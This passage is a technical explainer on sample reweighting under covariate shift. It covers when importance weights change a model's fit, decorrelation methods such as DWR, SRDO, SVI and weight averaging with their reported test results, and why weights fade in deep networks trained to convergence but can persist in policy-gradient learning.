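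### A model that can represent the true relation needs no weights

If the linear model in this example receives the product $S_1S_2$ as a fourth input, an unweighted fit gives the product a coefficient of 1 and $V$ a coefficient of 0. Weights of 5/9 and 5 give the same coefficients.

Under covariate shift, reweighting the data can change the best fit of a misspecified model, which cannot match the true relationship, but not that of a well-specified model, which can. For example, the best straight line through the curve $y=x^2$ has slope 1 if the data lies evenly between 0 and 1, and slope 3 if it lies evenly between 1 and 2, so weights that shift the data change the line. A quadratic model fits the curve exactly in both cases, whatever the weights.

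*When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves this for kernel ridge regression, a family that includes linear models, very flexible smooth functions and an approximation to wide neural networks. As the data grows, the fit converges to the function in the model class closest to the truth, with distance measured under the weighted distribution. If the class contains the true function, the fit converges to it under any weights, but otherwise the limit can depend on the weights. Flexible models can also be misspecified, for example when the class contains only smooth functions and the true one has a jump.

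For well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters there is a stronger result. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary unweighted maximum likelihood is the best possible method up to a constant factor, even against methods that know the test distribution of the inputs. Its excess loss in the test environment is on the order of

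$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n},$$

where $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$, the Fisher information matrices, measure how much one sample from the training or the test environment reveals about the parameters. For linear regression they are proportional to the covariance matrices of the features. Suppose the right grip is a linear function of mass and height plus noise, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 in training. The trace is 2 if the correlation stays the same at test time and 4.25 if it reverses to −0.6. Reversal thus costs about as much accuracy as losing half the data, and more data makes up for it.

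Ge and colleagues find that weighting can become the best choice when the model is misspecified, but their weights are the ratio of the test density to the training density, which requires knowledge of the test environment. Decorrelation aims for a distribution with independent features because the test environment is unknown. The resulting model may not be the best one for any particular environment. In the coin example, if $V$ still equals $Y$ 90% of the time at test, the unweighted model does better, with an error of 0.36.

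### The same argument for policies

Let $p(s)$ be the frequency of state $s$ in the training data, $w(s)$ its weight and $L(s,a)$ the loss for taking action $a$ there. Weighted training looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)\,L\big(s,\pi(s)\big).$$

If the policy can choose its action in each state independently, it minimises the weighted sum of the losses by minimising the loss in each state. Multiplying one state's loss by 0.625 and another's by 2.5 does not change the best action in either, so the optimal policy is the same under any positive weights.

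In reinforcement learning the loss is not fixed in advance, because the return from an action depends on what the policy does afterwards. The conclusion still holds if the state contains everything relevant to the task, because a single policy can then achieve the highest possible return from every state, and therefore maximise any positively weighted average of those returns.

Sample weights do matter to a policy that cannot make all these choices separately, such as one that receives only an object's height. They can also matter before gradient descent reaches the optimum, while the policy still relies partly on height. With little data, even a flexible policy may fit the common states by relying on the wrong feature. The case for reweighting therefore rests on limited capacity, training or data, and limited capacity is less of a problem for a large network than for a linear model.

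### New combinations of familiar values

The assumptions of Xu and colleagues also limit the guarantee to new environments with the same support as the training data, meaning the same set of possible feature combinations. Suppose a robot trains on objects of 1 and 2 kilograms, on a low shelf and a high one, with 2-kilogram objects rarely on the high shelf. A warehouse where most of the 2-kilogram objects are on the high shelf has the same support, because that combination did occur in training. A 3-kilogram object is outside the support. The training data doesn't determine the right grip for it, and no positive weights on the existing samples can supply that information.

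The practical limit is less strict for irrelevant features. If a linear model gives colour a coefficient of exactly zero, a colour it has never encountered cannot affect its prediction. This holds because the model is linear, and it helps only if the new colour is also irrelevant. In a neural encoder, an unfamiliar colour in the image may change all the latent features at once.

### The error with finite data

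Real weights are estimates from a finite sample. Xu and colleagues bound the resulting error in the coefficients. Let $\hat\beta$ be the coefficients from $n$ samples with estimated weights, and $\beta$ those from unlimited data with perfect weights. With probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$,

$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4\delta\sigma^2\,(d+2\sqrt{td}+2t)}{n\,D}\;+\;\frac{8\delta B^2C^2(1+\varepsilon)(1+\sqrt{8t})^2}{n\,D^2}\;+\;\frac{4\varepsilon^2M}{D^2}\;+\;o(1/n),$$

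$$D=\Lambda-\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^4}.$$

The first term comes from noise of size $\sigma$ in the outcome. It grows with the number of features $d$ and with $\delta$, an upper limit on the estimated weights. In the second term, which comes from misspecification, $C$ is the largest gap between the true average outcome and the linear model, and $B$ is the largest length of a feature vector. Both terms shrink in proportion to $1/n$.

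The third term comes from errors in the weights, whose root mean square is $\varepsilon$. $M$ is a constant that depends on the data and the ideal weights. The term does not contain $n$, so more data does not shrink it if a method keeps making the same error in the weights. In the coin example, DWR leaves all weights at 1 instead of 5/9 and 5, so $\varepsilon$ is 1.33 at any sample size.

All three terms get worse as $D$ approaches zero. Here $\Lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix, which is 1 for independent features of variance 1 and close to 0 if some features remain nearly redundant. The bound applies only if $D$ is positive and $n$ is at least $6\delta B^2(\log d+t)/D$.

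These conditions are hard to meet. In one example, ten features take values 1 and −1, one pair is as correlated as mass and height, and the rest are independent. The correct weights are again 0.625 and 2.5, and $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|^4}$ is 10, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.1. Equal weights have an error of 0.75. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 95% confidence, the bound requires about 1,900 samples, and its third term is then at least four times the squared length of $\beta$, so even setting every coefficient to zero would satisfy the bound. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and little noise, the third term drops to 5 or 6% of the squared length. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it guarantees little at the accuracy one can expect from estimated weights.

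### What uneven weights cost

Uneven weights also waste data. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For two balanced binary features with correlation $r$, half of all possible combinations are common and half are rare. Each common combination has probability $(1+r)/4$ and a weight of $1/(1+r)$, while each rare one has probability $(1-r)/4$ and a weight of $1/(1-r)$. The mean square of the weights is

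$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+r}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-r}=\frac{1}{1-r^2},$$

so $n_{\text{eff}}=(1-r^2)\,n$. Of 100 states, 64 remain at a correlation of 0.6 and about 8 at 0.96. In the second case, the data contains a single heavy object on a high shelf and a single light one on a low shelf. Each gets a weight of 25, and together they make up half the weighted data.

Decorrelating weights increase the variance of some coefficients more than others. In a linear regression on mass and height without an intercept, they do not increase the variance of either coefficient, because the common states and the rare states determine different combinations of the two. But if the regression includes a third feature, independent of both, the weights multiply the variance of its coefficient by 1.56.

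Continuous features are harder. For two normally distributed features with correlation $r$, the mean square of the density-ratio weights is

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{1-4r^2}}\qquad\text{for } r<0.5,$$

and infinite from 0.5 upwards. The effective sample size is about 71% of $n$ at a correlation of 0.4. Above 0.5, its share of $n$ tends to zero as the dataset grows, because larger samples contain more extreme points. At a correlation of 0.9, a sample one standard deviation above the mean on one feature and one below it on the other has a weight of about 3,500.

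Practical methods therefore cap the weights. For SRDO, Xu and colleagues restrict them to between $1/\gamma$ and $\gamma$, with $\gamma$ set to 5, 10 or 20. A cap reduces variance but leaves some of the dependence. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that weighted regression can converge faster with a well-chosen cap than with the exact ratio.

### Tests on synthetic data

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on data with five relevant and five irrelevant features. The outcome was a linear function of the relevant features plus a nonlinear term, either a product of three features or a small random neural network. To create a spurious correlation, they kept each sample with a probability that fell quickly as two of the irrelevant features moved away from the predictable part of the outcome. A bias rate $r$ sets the strength and direction of the correlation. At $r=2.5$, if one of the two features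 matched exactly, a sample was kept 40% of the time when the other was off by 0.1 and about 1% of the time when it was off by 0.5.

Each method ranked the ten features using 10,000 samples from one environment. The researchers then trained a small neural network on the top five and tested it in ten environments, half of which had the correlation reversed. DWR and SRDO identified the relevant features better than eight other selection methods, including ordinary least squares, lasso and random forests, and the networks trained on their selections had the lowest average error. SRDO put all five relevant features first in each of the eight rankings the paper lists. DWR handled the product well but failed on the neural-network outcome when the spurious correlation was strong, as one would expect from a method that removes only covariance.

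The weights served here only to choose features, so their unevenness did not add noise to the final network. The relevant features were also nearly independent, with a correlation of about 0.24 between neighbours before selection, so decorrelating them did little harm.

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* reports harder tests, with correlations of 0.7 or 0.9 among the relevant features and as few as 1,000 samples. This time, DWR and SRDO used their weights directly in the regression. The results below are averages over ten runs, with the mean error across test environments first and the error in the worst environment second.

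| Correlation within relevant / irrelevant features | Bias rate | Samples | Least squares | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.393 / 0.502 | 0.600 / 0.701 | 0.405 / 0.486 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.1 | 2,000 | 0.388 / 0.469 | 0.464 / 0.537 | 0.410 / 0.465 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 2.1 | 15,000 | 0.382 / 0.461 | 0.391 / 0.441 | 0.428 / 0.485 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.1 | 1,000 | 0.532 / 0.732 | 0.519 / 0.613 | 0.460 / 0.568 |
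| 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0.602 / 0.860 | 0.861 / 1.070 | 0.488 / 0.618 |
| 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.5 | 2,000 | 0.602 / 0.877 | 0.682 / 0.772 | 0.496 / 0.581 |

DWR has a higher mean error than ordinary least squares in five of the six settings. The gap is largest with 1,000 samples and nearly disappears with 15,000, which is consistent with its weights leaving too small an effective sample. SRDO has a clearly lower error than least squares when the irrelevant features are also correlated with each other, and a slightly higher error when they aren't. SRDO's error in the first three rows does not fall with more data, so sample size cannot be its only problem.

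Reweighting looks better on worst-case error. SRDO has a lower worst-case error than least squares in five settings, and DWR does in three. In the last row, the standard deviation of error across environments is 0.040 for DWR and 0.217 for least squares. A user who cares most about the worst environment might accept DWR's higher average error.

In these experiments, reweighting helps only when the model is misspecified. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, which uses the same kind of data, states that with a correctly specified model, least squares or a neural network would find the relevant features without reweighting. In its nonlinear tests, a network with 10 hidden units has to predict outcomes generated by a network with 100. All three papers come from overlapping teams and create the spurious correlation by the same kind of selection, so their agreement is weaker evidence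 than agreement among three independent studies.

### Combining weights with sparse selection

A correlation between two relevant features cannot make the model rely on an irrelevant one, so removing it reduces the effective sample size for no benefit. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* proposes a method, SVI, that is designed to leave such correlations in place.

Its theoretical basis is a result about the lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients that sets small ones to exactly zero. The lasso selects the right features, with a probability that approaches 1 as the data grows, if

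$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(V,S)\,\operatorname{Cov}(S)^{-1}\operatorname{sign}(\beta_S)\big|\le 1-\eta$$

for some positive $\eta$, where $S$ now stands for the relevant features, $V$ for the irrelevant ones and $\beta_S$ for the true coefficients. Suppose three independent relevant features all raise the outcome, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with an irrelevant one. The left side is then 1.2, and the lasso can go wrong. Weights that reduce the correlations to 0.3 bring it down to 0.9, which is low enough. With a sparsity penalty, the weights therefore need only weaken the dependence. The proof also needs the nonlinear part of the outcome to be uncorrelated with the irrelevant features, a condition that the coin example violates.

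SVI alternates between two steps. One learns DWR weights. The other fits a weighted model in which every feature passes through a gate, with a penalty on the number of open gates. The result is a value $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1 for each feature, which serves as the probability that the feature is relevant. In the next round, the method multiplies the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ in the DWR loss by

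$$A_{ij}=1-\mu_i\mu_j .$$

If both features appear relevant, the factor is near 0 and their correlation can stay. Otherwise, the method keeps removing the correlation. After the last round, SVI discards the features with low gates and trains a new model on the rest. A version for nonlinear relations takes its weights from SRDO and runs only once.

With 1,000 samples, a bias rate of 2.5 and correlations of 0.9 among the relevant features, SVI had a mean error of 0.356, compared with 0.435 for least squares. Each component alone did worse than least squares, with an error of 0.586 for DWR and 0.498 for the gates without weights. A single round of SVI gave 0.374, so most of the improvement came from combining the two and a smaller part from repetition. On small datasets, DWR reduced the effective sample size to as little as a tenth of the real one, and SVI raised it considerably. The nonlinear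 version of SVI had a larger advantage, with an error of 0.126 on 25,000 samples at a bias rate of 2.2, compared with 0.498 for an ordinary network and 0.469 for SRDO.

The feedback can also preserve the wrong correlations: if an irrelevant feature gets a high gate early on, the next round keeps its correlation with the relevant ones. SVI assumes that the irrelevant features are only weakly correlated with each other. When *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* tested it with correlations of 0.7, a bias rate of 2.5 and 1,000 samples, its error was 0.706, compared with 0.602 for least squares.

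### Averaging several sets of weights

Sample weight averaging (SAWA) is a simpler remedy. Gradient descent can reach different sets of decorrelating weights from different random starting points, so SAWA learns ten sets and averages them sample by sample. The runs are independent and can be done in parallel. Averaging more than ten sets brought negligible further improvement.

The expected squared error of an average of $K$ sets has three parts: the squared bias of the learning method, its variance divided by $K$, and $(K-1)/K$ times the covariance between different runs. Averaging reduces the variance term and helps more when the runs differ. It does not reduce the bias, so it cannot help DWR detect a dependence that covariance misses.

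*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* proves that the average of two valid solutions is also valid for a stricter form of DWR, which fixes the weighted mean of each feature at zero and so makes every condition linear in the weights. This does not always hold for plain DWR. In the grasping data, of the two most even sets of decorrelating weights, one puts 72% of the total weight on heavy objects and the other puts 28%. Their average gives the common states a weight of 0.75 and the rare ones a weight of 2, which leaves a correlation of 0.2.

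In the synthetic tests, averaging lowered the mean error of DWR, SRDO and SVI in every setting:

| Setting (correlations, bias rate, samples) | Least squares | DWR, averaged | SRDO, averaged | SVI | SVI, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1, 2.1, 1,000 | 0.393 | 0.507 | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.359 |
| 0.9 / 0.1, 2.1, 2,000 | 0.388 | 0.407 | 0.407 | 0.380 | 0.376 |
| 0.9 / 0.1, 2.1, 15,000 | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.418 | 0.409 | 0.340 |
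| 0.7 / 0.7, 2.1, 1,000 | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.455 | 0.518 | 0.456 |
| 0.7 / 0.7, 2.5, 1,000 | 0.602 | 0.853 | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.653 |
| 0.7 / 0.7, 2.5, 2,000 | 0.602 | 0.563 | 0.488 | 0.458 | 0.439 |

Averaged DWR still has a much higher error than least squares in the first row, 0.507 against 0.393, and barely improves on plain DWR in the fifth. Averaging helped most in the nonlinear tests, where it reduced SRDO's error from 0.469 to 0.201 at a bias rate of 2.2. SVI with averaged weights has a lower error than least squares in every row except the fifth, but no method is best throughout.

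Both remedies also had some success on real data. In one test, models learned to predict house prices in King County in the United States from houses built between 1900 and 1919, and were tested on houses from five later periods. SVI had the lowest error in four of the five, and averaging helped the reweighting methods in most cases. In another test, models learned from census data on white women to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. All methods did about equally well on other groups of women but worse on men, where SVI's performance dropped least. The theorems may not apply to either task, because the relation between price and a house's features can change with the house's age, and the relation between income and education or occupation can differ between men and women.

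## Whether sample weights change what a deep network learns

A deep network can often fit its whole training set, which leaves no errors for the sample weights to trade off. Studies of networks trained to convergence found that sample weights hardly matter, but experiments with StableNet found clear gains from reweighting. Much of this conflict seems to come from differences in how long researchers trained their networks and how strongly they regularised them.

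### StableNet on image data

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on four image datasets. PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. VLCS has photographs of five kinds of object, taken from four older datasets. NICO has 19 categories, each in ten contexts such as "on grass" or "running". MNIST-M has handwritten digits on patches from 200 background images. Each style, source dataset, context or background image counts as a domain, the counterpart of an environment in reinforcement learning.

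In the classic setting, three domains supply similar numbers of training images, and a fourth supplies the test images. In the unbalanced setting, one training domain supplies up to five times as many images as each of the other two. In the flexible setting, each category has its own set of domains, as when birds appear in trees but not in water. The adversarial setting adds a misleading background, which is common behind one digit in training but appears behind a different digit in the test.

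| Setting | Dataset | Ordinary training (% correct) | StableNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | PACS | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| Classic | VLCS | 72.5 | 77.7 |
| Unbalanced, 5:1:1 | PACS | 72.9 | 79.7 |
| Unbalanced, 5:1:1 | VLCS | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| Unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | PACS | 39.0 | 45.1 |
| Unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | VLCS | 73.8 | 79.2 |
| Unbalanced and flexible, 5:1:1 | NICO | 51.7 | 59.8 |

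All these networks are ResNet-18s, a standard image classifier. StableNet gains 5 to 8 percentage points, but the gain does not grow steadily with the imbalance. On PACS the gain was 6.7 points at a ratio of 5:1:1, 4.4 at 3:1:1, 4.9 at 2:1:1 and 4.8 in the classic setting. Ordinary training scored 75.5% at 2:1:1 and 78.1% at the less balanced 3:1:1, so the choice of training images alone can shift accuracy by a few points.

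StableNet's lead over rival methods is smaller. RSC, a regularisation method, beat it on PACS in the classic setting with 85.2%. Zhang and colleagues ran the main rivals with the settings from the rivals' original papers, which may not suit unbalanced data. At 3:1:1, their table shows three rivals ahead of StableNet on one of the four VLCS domains, although they write that it beat every rival on all four.

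MNIST-M gives the clearest evidence because Zhang and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation. They used a small convolutional network here.

| Share of a digit's training images with its dominant background | Ordinary training (% correct) | StableNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| 70% | 88.1 | 91.2 |
| 80% | 81.5 | 87.0 |
| 90% | 68.4 | 75.7 |
| 95% | 66.1 | 75.5 |

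StableNet gained only 0.4 points with random backgrounds. The gain rose to 9.4 points as the correlation got stronger, which we would expect if the weights counteract it.

However, the theory of perfect weights doesn't explain these gains. Each background image in the adversarial training set occurs with only one digit, so no weights can make digit and background image independent. The other settings also test combinations of category and domain that never occur in training. The weights can still make a digit's dominant background less dominant and decorrelate colours and textures that several backgrounds share.

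The ablations, which changed one part of the method at a time, used NICO. Removing only linear correlation worked less well than also removing nonlinear dependence. Accuracy varied noticeably between runs without the memory of earlier batches, and a larger memory raised accuracy slightly. None of the ablations assigned the learned weights to random images, which would separate the effect of decorrelation from that of uneven weighting. The comparison with focal loss, which gives more weight to images the network classifies poorly, is a partial substitute. At 3:1:1, focal loss did worse than ordinary training on both PACS (76.1% against 78.1%) and VLCS (59.9% against 65.2%), so uneven weights alone are not enough to improve accuracy.

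### The maximum-margin limit

Suppose a linear classifier gives input $x_i$ the score $\theta\cdot x_i$ and predicts the label, 1 or −1, from its sign. If $y_i$ is the true label, the margin $z_i = y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Once the margin is well above zero, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-z_i}$, and a sample weight changes it to

$$w_i\,e^{-z_i} = e^{-(z_i-\ln w_i)} .$$

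The weight has the same effect as subtracting the constant $\ln w_i$ from the margin. If some $\theta$ classifies every sample correctly, doubling it doubles all the margins and lowers the loss further. Training therefore keeps lengthening $\theta$ without limit, while $\ln w_i$ stays the same and eventually becomes negligible. The samples with the smallest margins then dominate the loss, and the direction of $\theta$ converges to the solution of

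$$\max_{\|u\|=1}\;\min_i\; y_i\,u\cdot x_i .$$

This is the maximum-margin solution, which a support vector machine also finds. It depends on where the samples lie but not on their weights.

The effect of the weights fades slowly during training. The two weights in the grasping data, 0.625 and 2.5, differ by a factor of four, so they shift the margins by $\ln 4 = 1.39$ relative to each other. That is 20% of a margin of 7 and 10% of a margin of 14. A linear model's margins grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 7 to 14 takes about a thousand times as many steps.

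Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether realistic networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). One class had up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end that number had no clear relation to the weights.

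The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, while runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from majority votes over nine runs, which smooth out some random variation, but they don't suggest that the weights mattered more than the seed. Flipping 5% of the training labels did not change the result, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.

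The weights lost their influence only long after the networks had fitted all their training data. Practitioners usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but its predictions under extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle.

Byrd and Lipton's weights depended only on the class, whereas decorrelating weights also vary within a class. The maximum-margin argument applies to both, since it holds for any fixed positive weights.

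### Larger networks and rare combinations

The maximum-margin solution can be a bad one when the training data contain spurious correlations. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied two image tasks in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network has to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. In Waterbirds, it has to distinguish water birds from land birds, most of which appear in front of a matching background. They divided each dataset into four groups by label and spurious attribute, weighted each group by the inverse of its share, and measured the error in the worst group. These weights make the label independent of the attribute, much as the weights in the grasping example do for mass and height.

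They then varied model size. On CelebA, they varied the width of a small ResNet from 1 to 96. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained a logistic regression on 1 to 10,000 random features of the images. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and models that fitted all the training data had errors of at least 42.4%. Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew.

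Sagawa and colleagues explain this by how much a model has to memorise. A model memorises a training sample when it fits that sample through details that occur in no other sample. Suppose the mass sensor in the grasping example is faulty and is right in 70% of the states in every cell of the table. Height still matches the correct grip in 80 of the 100 states. Each state also has a private input that is 1 for that state and 0 for all others, so a linear model can memorise any state by giving its private input a large coefficient.

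The maximum-margin solution is equivalent to the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares that keep every margin at least 1. In this example, the sensor's coefficient is 0.27 and height's is 0.53. In a new state, the model follows height whenever the two disagree, and it is wrong about every heavy object on a high shelf. Relying on height gives a smaller sum of squares because height is wrong in only 20 states, compared with 30 for the sensor. Sample weights of 0.625 and 2.5 don't change the solution. Without the private inputs, the model cannot fit every state, and the same weights reduce the height coefficient to zero. The model then follows the sensor and is right in 70% of the states in every cell.

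Removing common states works even with the private inputs. If the training set has ten states from each cell, height carries no information about the grip, and the maximum-margin solution gives height a coefficient of zero. Removing states differs from drawing them with replacement in proportion to their weights, which repeats the rare states but still includes nearly all the common ones if training continues long enough.

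The same remedy worked on real images. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group in CelebA to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with sample weights, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that removing images from one class shifted the network's predictions, and that weights could not undo the shift.

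Two properties of the data determined whether larger models did worse. In simulations with 3,000 samples, 90% of which followed the spurious correlation, the worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large ones. Larger models did better when only half the samples followed the correlation and the other half contradicted it, or when the spurious feature was noisy enough compared with the relevant one. The evidence that large models fail is therefore strongest when most samples follow the spurious correlation and the spurious feature is easy to read, as an image background often is.

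### Weights that change during training

StableNet relearns its weights for every batch, so a result about fixed weights might not apply to it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to weights that change. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.

Their simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than samples. Each gradient step changes the parameters by

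$$-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $q_i^{(t)}$ the weight of sample $i$ at step $t$. Every step is a combination of the input vectors, whatever the weights. If these vectors are linearly independent, only one combination of them, added to the starting point, fits all the targets exactly. A model that reaches zero training error must therefore end there. The weights influence its path but not its destination.

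Zhai and colleagues prove nearly the same result for very wide neural networks with squared error, if each sample's weight settles at a positive value. With a small penalty on the parameters, if the training loss still falls below $\varepsilon$, the outputs of the weighted and unweighted networks differ by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, even on new inputs. In a demonstration with six images of digits, three training methods with different weights reached the same parameters with no penalty and with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, the parameters differed and the training loss no longer reached zero.

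These theorems apply only loosely to StableNet. They describe networks so wide that the features hardly change during training, whereas StableNet is meant to change which features the encoder learns. Its sample weights also depend on which images share a batch, so they may not converge. The theorems also assume unlimited training time, but StableNet trains for only 30 epochs on most datasets and 60 on NICO.

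### Ways to preserve the effect

Regularisation that stops the margins from growing without limit keeps the constant $\ln w_i$ significant. Byrd and Lipton found that sample weights still had some effect under an L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters. The weights had no effect under dropout, which switches off random units during training but does not stop the parameters from growing. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. The reason is unclear, because the network's final outputs still grew large.

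StableNet's experiments meet all these conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained briefly and used an L2 penalty and batch normalisation, so their gains do not contradict the theory of fully trained networks. Byrd and Lipton point out that under these conditions the size of the weights' effect depends on the penalty and the stopping time, so a user who computes exact decorrelating weights still doesn't know how much of the correlation the weights will remove from the trained network.

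Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) provide evidence in *Importance Tempering* that early stopping helps. Like Sagawa and colleagues, they trained small ResNets of different widths on CelebA with inverse-share weights, but they kept each network from the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their best network, at width 20, reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 74.4% for the best fully trained network of Sagawa and colleagues. Choosing the epoch this way requires validation images with group labels, but methods such as StableNet are meant for data without such labels.

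Lu and colleagues' own method changes the margins directly. Instead of multiplying the loss, it multiplies the network's output $q(x_i)$ inside the exponential:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \exp\big(-y_i\,q(x_i)\,f_{g_i}\big),$$

where $f_{g_i}$ is a positive factor for the group of sample $i$. For a broad class of networks, training then tends towards a solution with small parameters that satisfies

$$y_i\,q(x_i)\;\ge\;1/f_{g_i}.$$

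A factor of 0.3 thus requires a margin about 3.3 times as large, and this requirement remains as the parameters grow. In the example with the faulty sensor, requiring a margin of 3.3 for the 20 rare states makes them so hard to memorise that the height coefficient falls to zero.

The results below are worst-group accuracies in per cent. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which contradictions often contain words such as "never". Group DRO is a method that keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

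| Method | CelebA | CelebA, strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.1 | 47.8 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| Fixed weights | 82.1 | 83.8 | 88.0 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 88.3 | 88.9 | 91.4 | 77.7 |
| Importance tempering | 89.1 | 90.1 | 89.5 | 75.9 |

Fixed weights doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA, even without a strong penalty, but had no effect on MultiNLI. Tempering beat fixed weights on all three datasets. Its best result with the small ResNets, 86.7%, came at the largest width tested, so size is not harmful in itself. But the right factors depend on how noisy and how prominent each feature is, and Lu and colleagues conclude that users have to tune them by hand.

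Another reply changes the shape of the loss. Zhai and colleagues cite work on linear classifiers in which the loss falls as a power of the margin, $z^{-\alpha}$, instead of exponentially. If $\theta = Ru$, where $u$ is its direction and $R$ its length, the weighted loss is then approximately

$$R^{-\alpha}\sum_i w_i\,(y_i\,u\cdot x_i)^{-\alpha}.$$

Increasing $R$ shrinks every term by the same factor, so the best direction continues to depend on the weights.

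None of this guarantees gains outside standard test sets. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on realistic data in which weighting and related methods mostly failed to beat ordinary training, even with early stopping.

### What carries over to policies

The argument about convergence closely fits behaviour cloning, a kind of policy learning in which a network learns to reproduce the actions in a fixed set of demonstrations. If the network is large and trains for many epochs, it can fit all the demonstrations, and sample weights should then lose their influence as they do in image classification. Byrd and Lipton mention an imitation-learning algorithm that in theory needs importance weights, but its developers found that it worked without them.

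The theorems of Zhai and colleagues require training error to vanish, so they do not apply to reinforcement learning from the agent's own experience. The agent keeps encountering new states, and a network that estimates future rewards usually trains towards targets that include its own estimates for later states, so the targets change as it learns. Random rewards and transitions also keep the squared error above zero. The network stays closer to the early phase of training, in which sample weights have an effect, though not necessarily a useful one.

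Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, a paper mainly about training language-model agents on sequences of related tasks, analyse a small policy-gradient problem in an appendix. There are two contexts, $z=(0.6,\,0.4)$ and $z=(0.4,\,0.6)$, and the agent receives the first number as its reward for action 1 and the second for action 2. The first context occurs with probability $\rho$. The policy chooses action 1 with probability

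$$\sigma\big(w_1z_1-w_2z_2+b_1-b_2\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

The parameters $w_1$ and $w_2$ let the policy respond to the context, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ set a preference that does not depend on it. The agent learns by REINFORCE, which makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward they bring.

If both contexts are equally common, the expected updates leave the biases at zero, and the policy learns the better action in each. At $\rho=0.8$, the first updates push the biases towards action 1. In a simulation, the policy still favoured action 1 in the rarer context after 800,000 updates with 128 samples each. A policy that always chooses action 1 earns an average of 0.56 under the training mix and 0.44 if the mix reverses, compared with 0.6 for a policy that uses the context.

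In the limit of infinite training, the policy learns both contexts. Its log-odds for the better action differ between them by only $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is $\ln 4$ at $\rho=0.8$, the same fading constant as in the maximum-margin argument. But this limit has little practical meaning because, by Chen and colleagues' equations, the policy would need more than a trillion updates at the simulation's learning rate to recover from its early preference.

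Recovery is slow because the agent learns only from actions it takes. If $m$ is the log-odds of the better action in a context, the policy gradient changes $m$ in proportion to $\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))$, which approaches zero when the policy almost never chooses that action. The corresponding factor for the logistic loss is $1-\sigma(m)$, which approaches 1 in the same case. A supervised classifier therefore learns most from the samples it misjudges most, while a policy can stop learning from them. As a result, an imbalance that fades in supervised training can persist in a policy through any realistic amount of training.

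Chen and colleagues also add a small L2 penalty as a stand-in for limited capacity. With this penalty, the policy trained on equally common contexts performs equally well under every test mix, and policies trained at $\rho$ of 0.4 or 0.6 nearly do. Policies trained at $\rho$ of 0.3 and below or 0.7 and above strongly favour one action in both contexts, and their performance depends heavily on the test mix.

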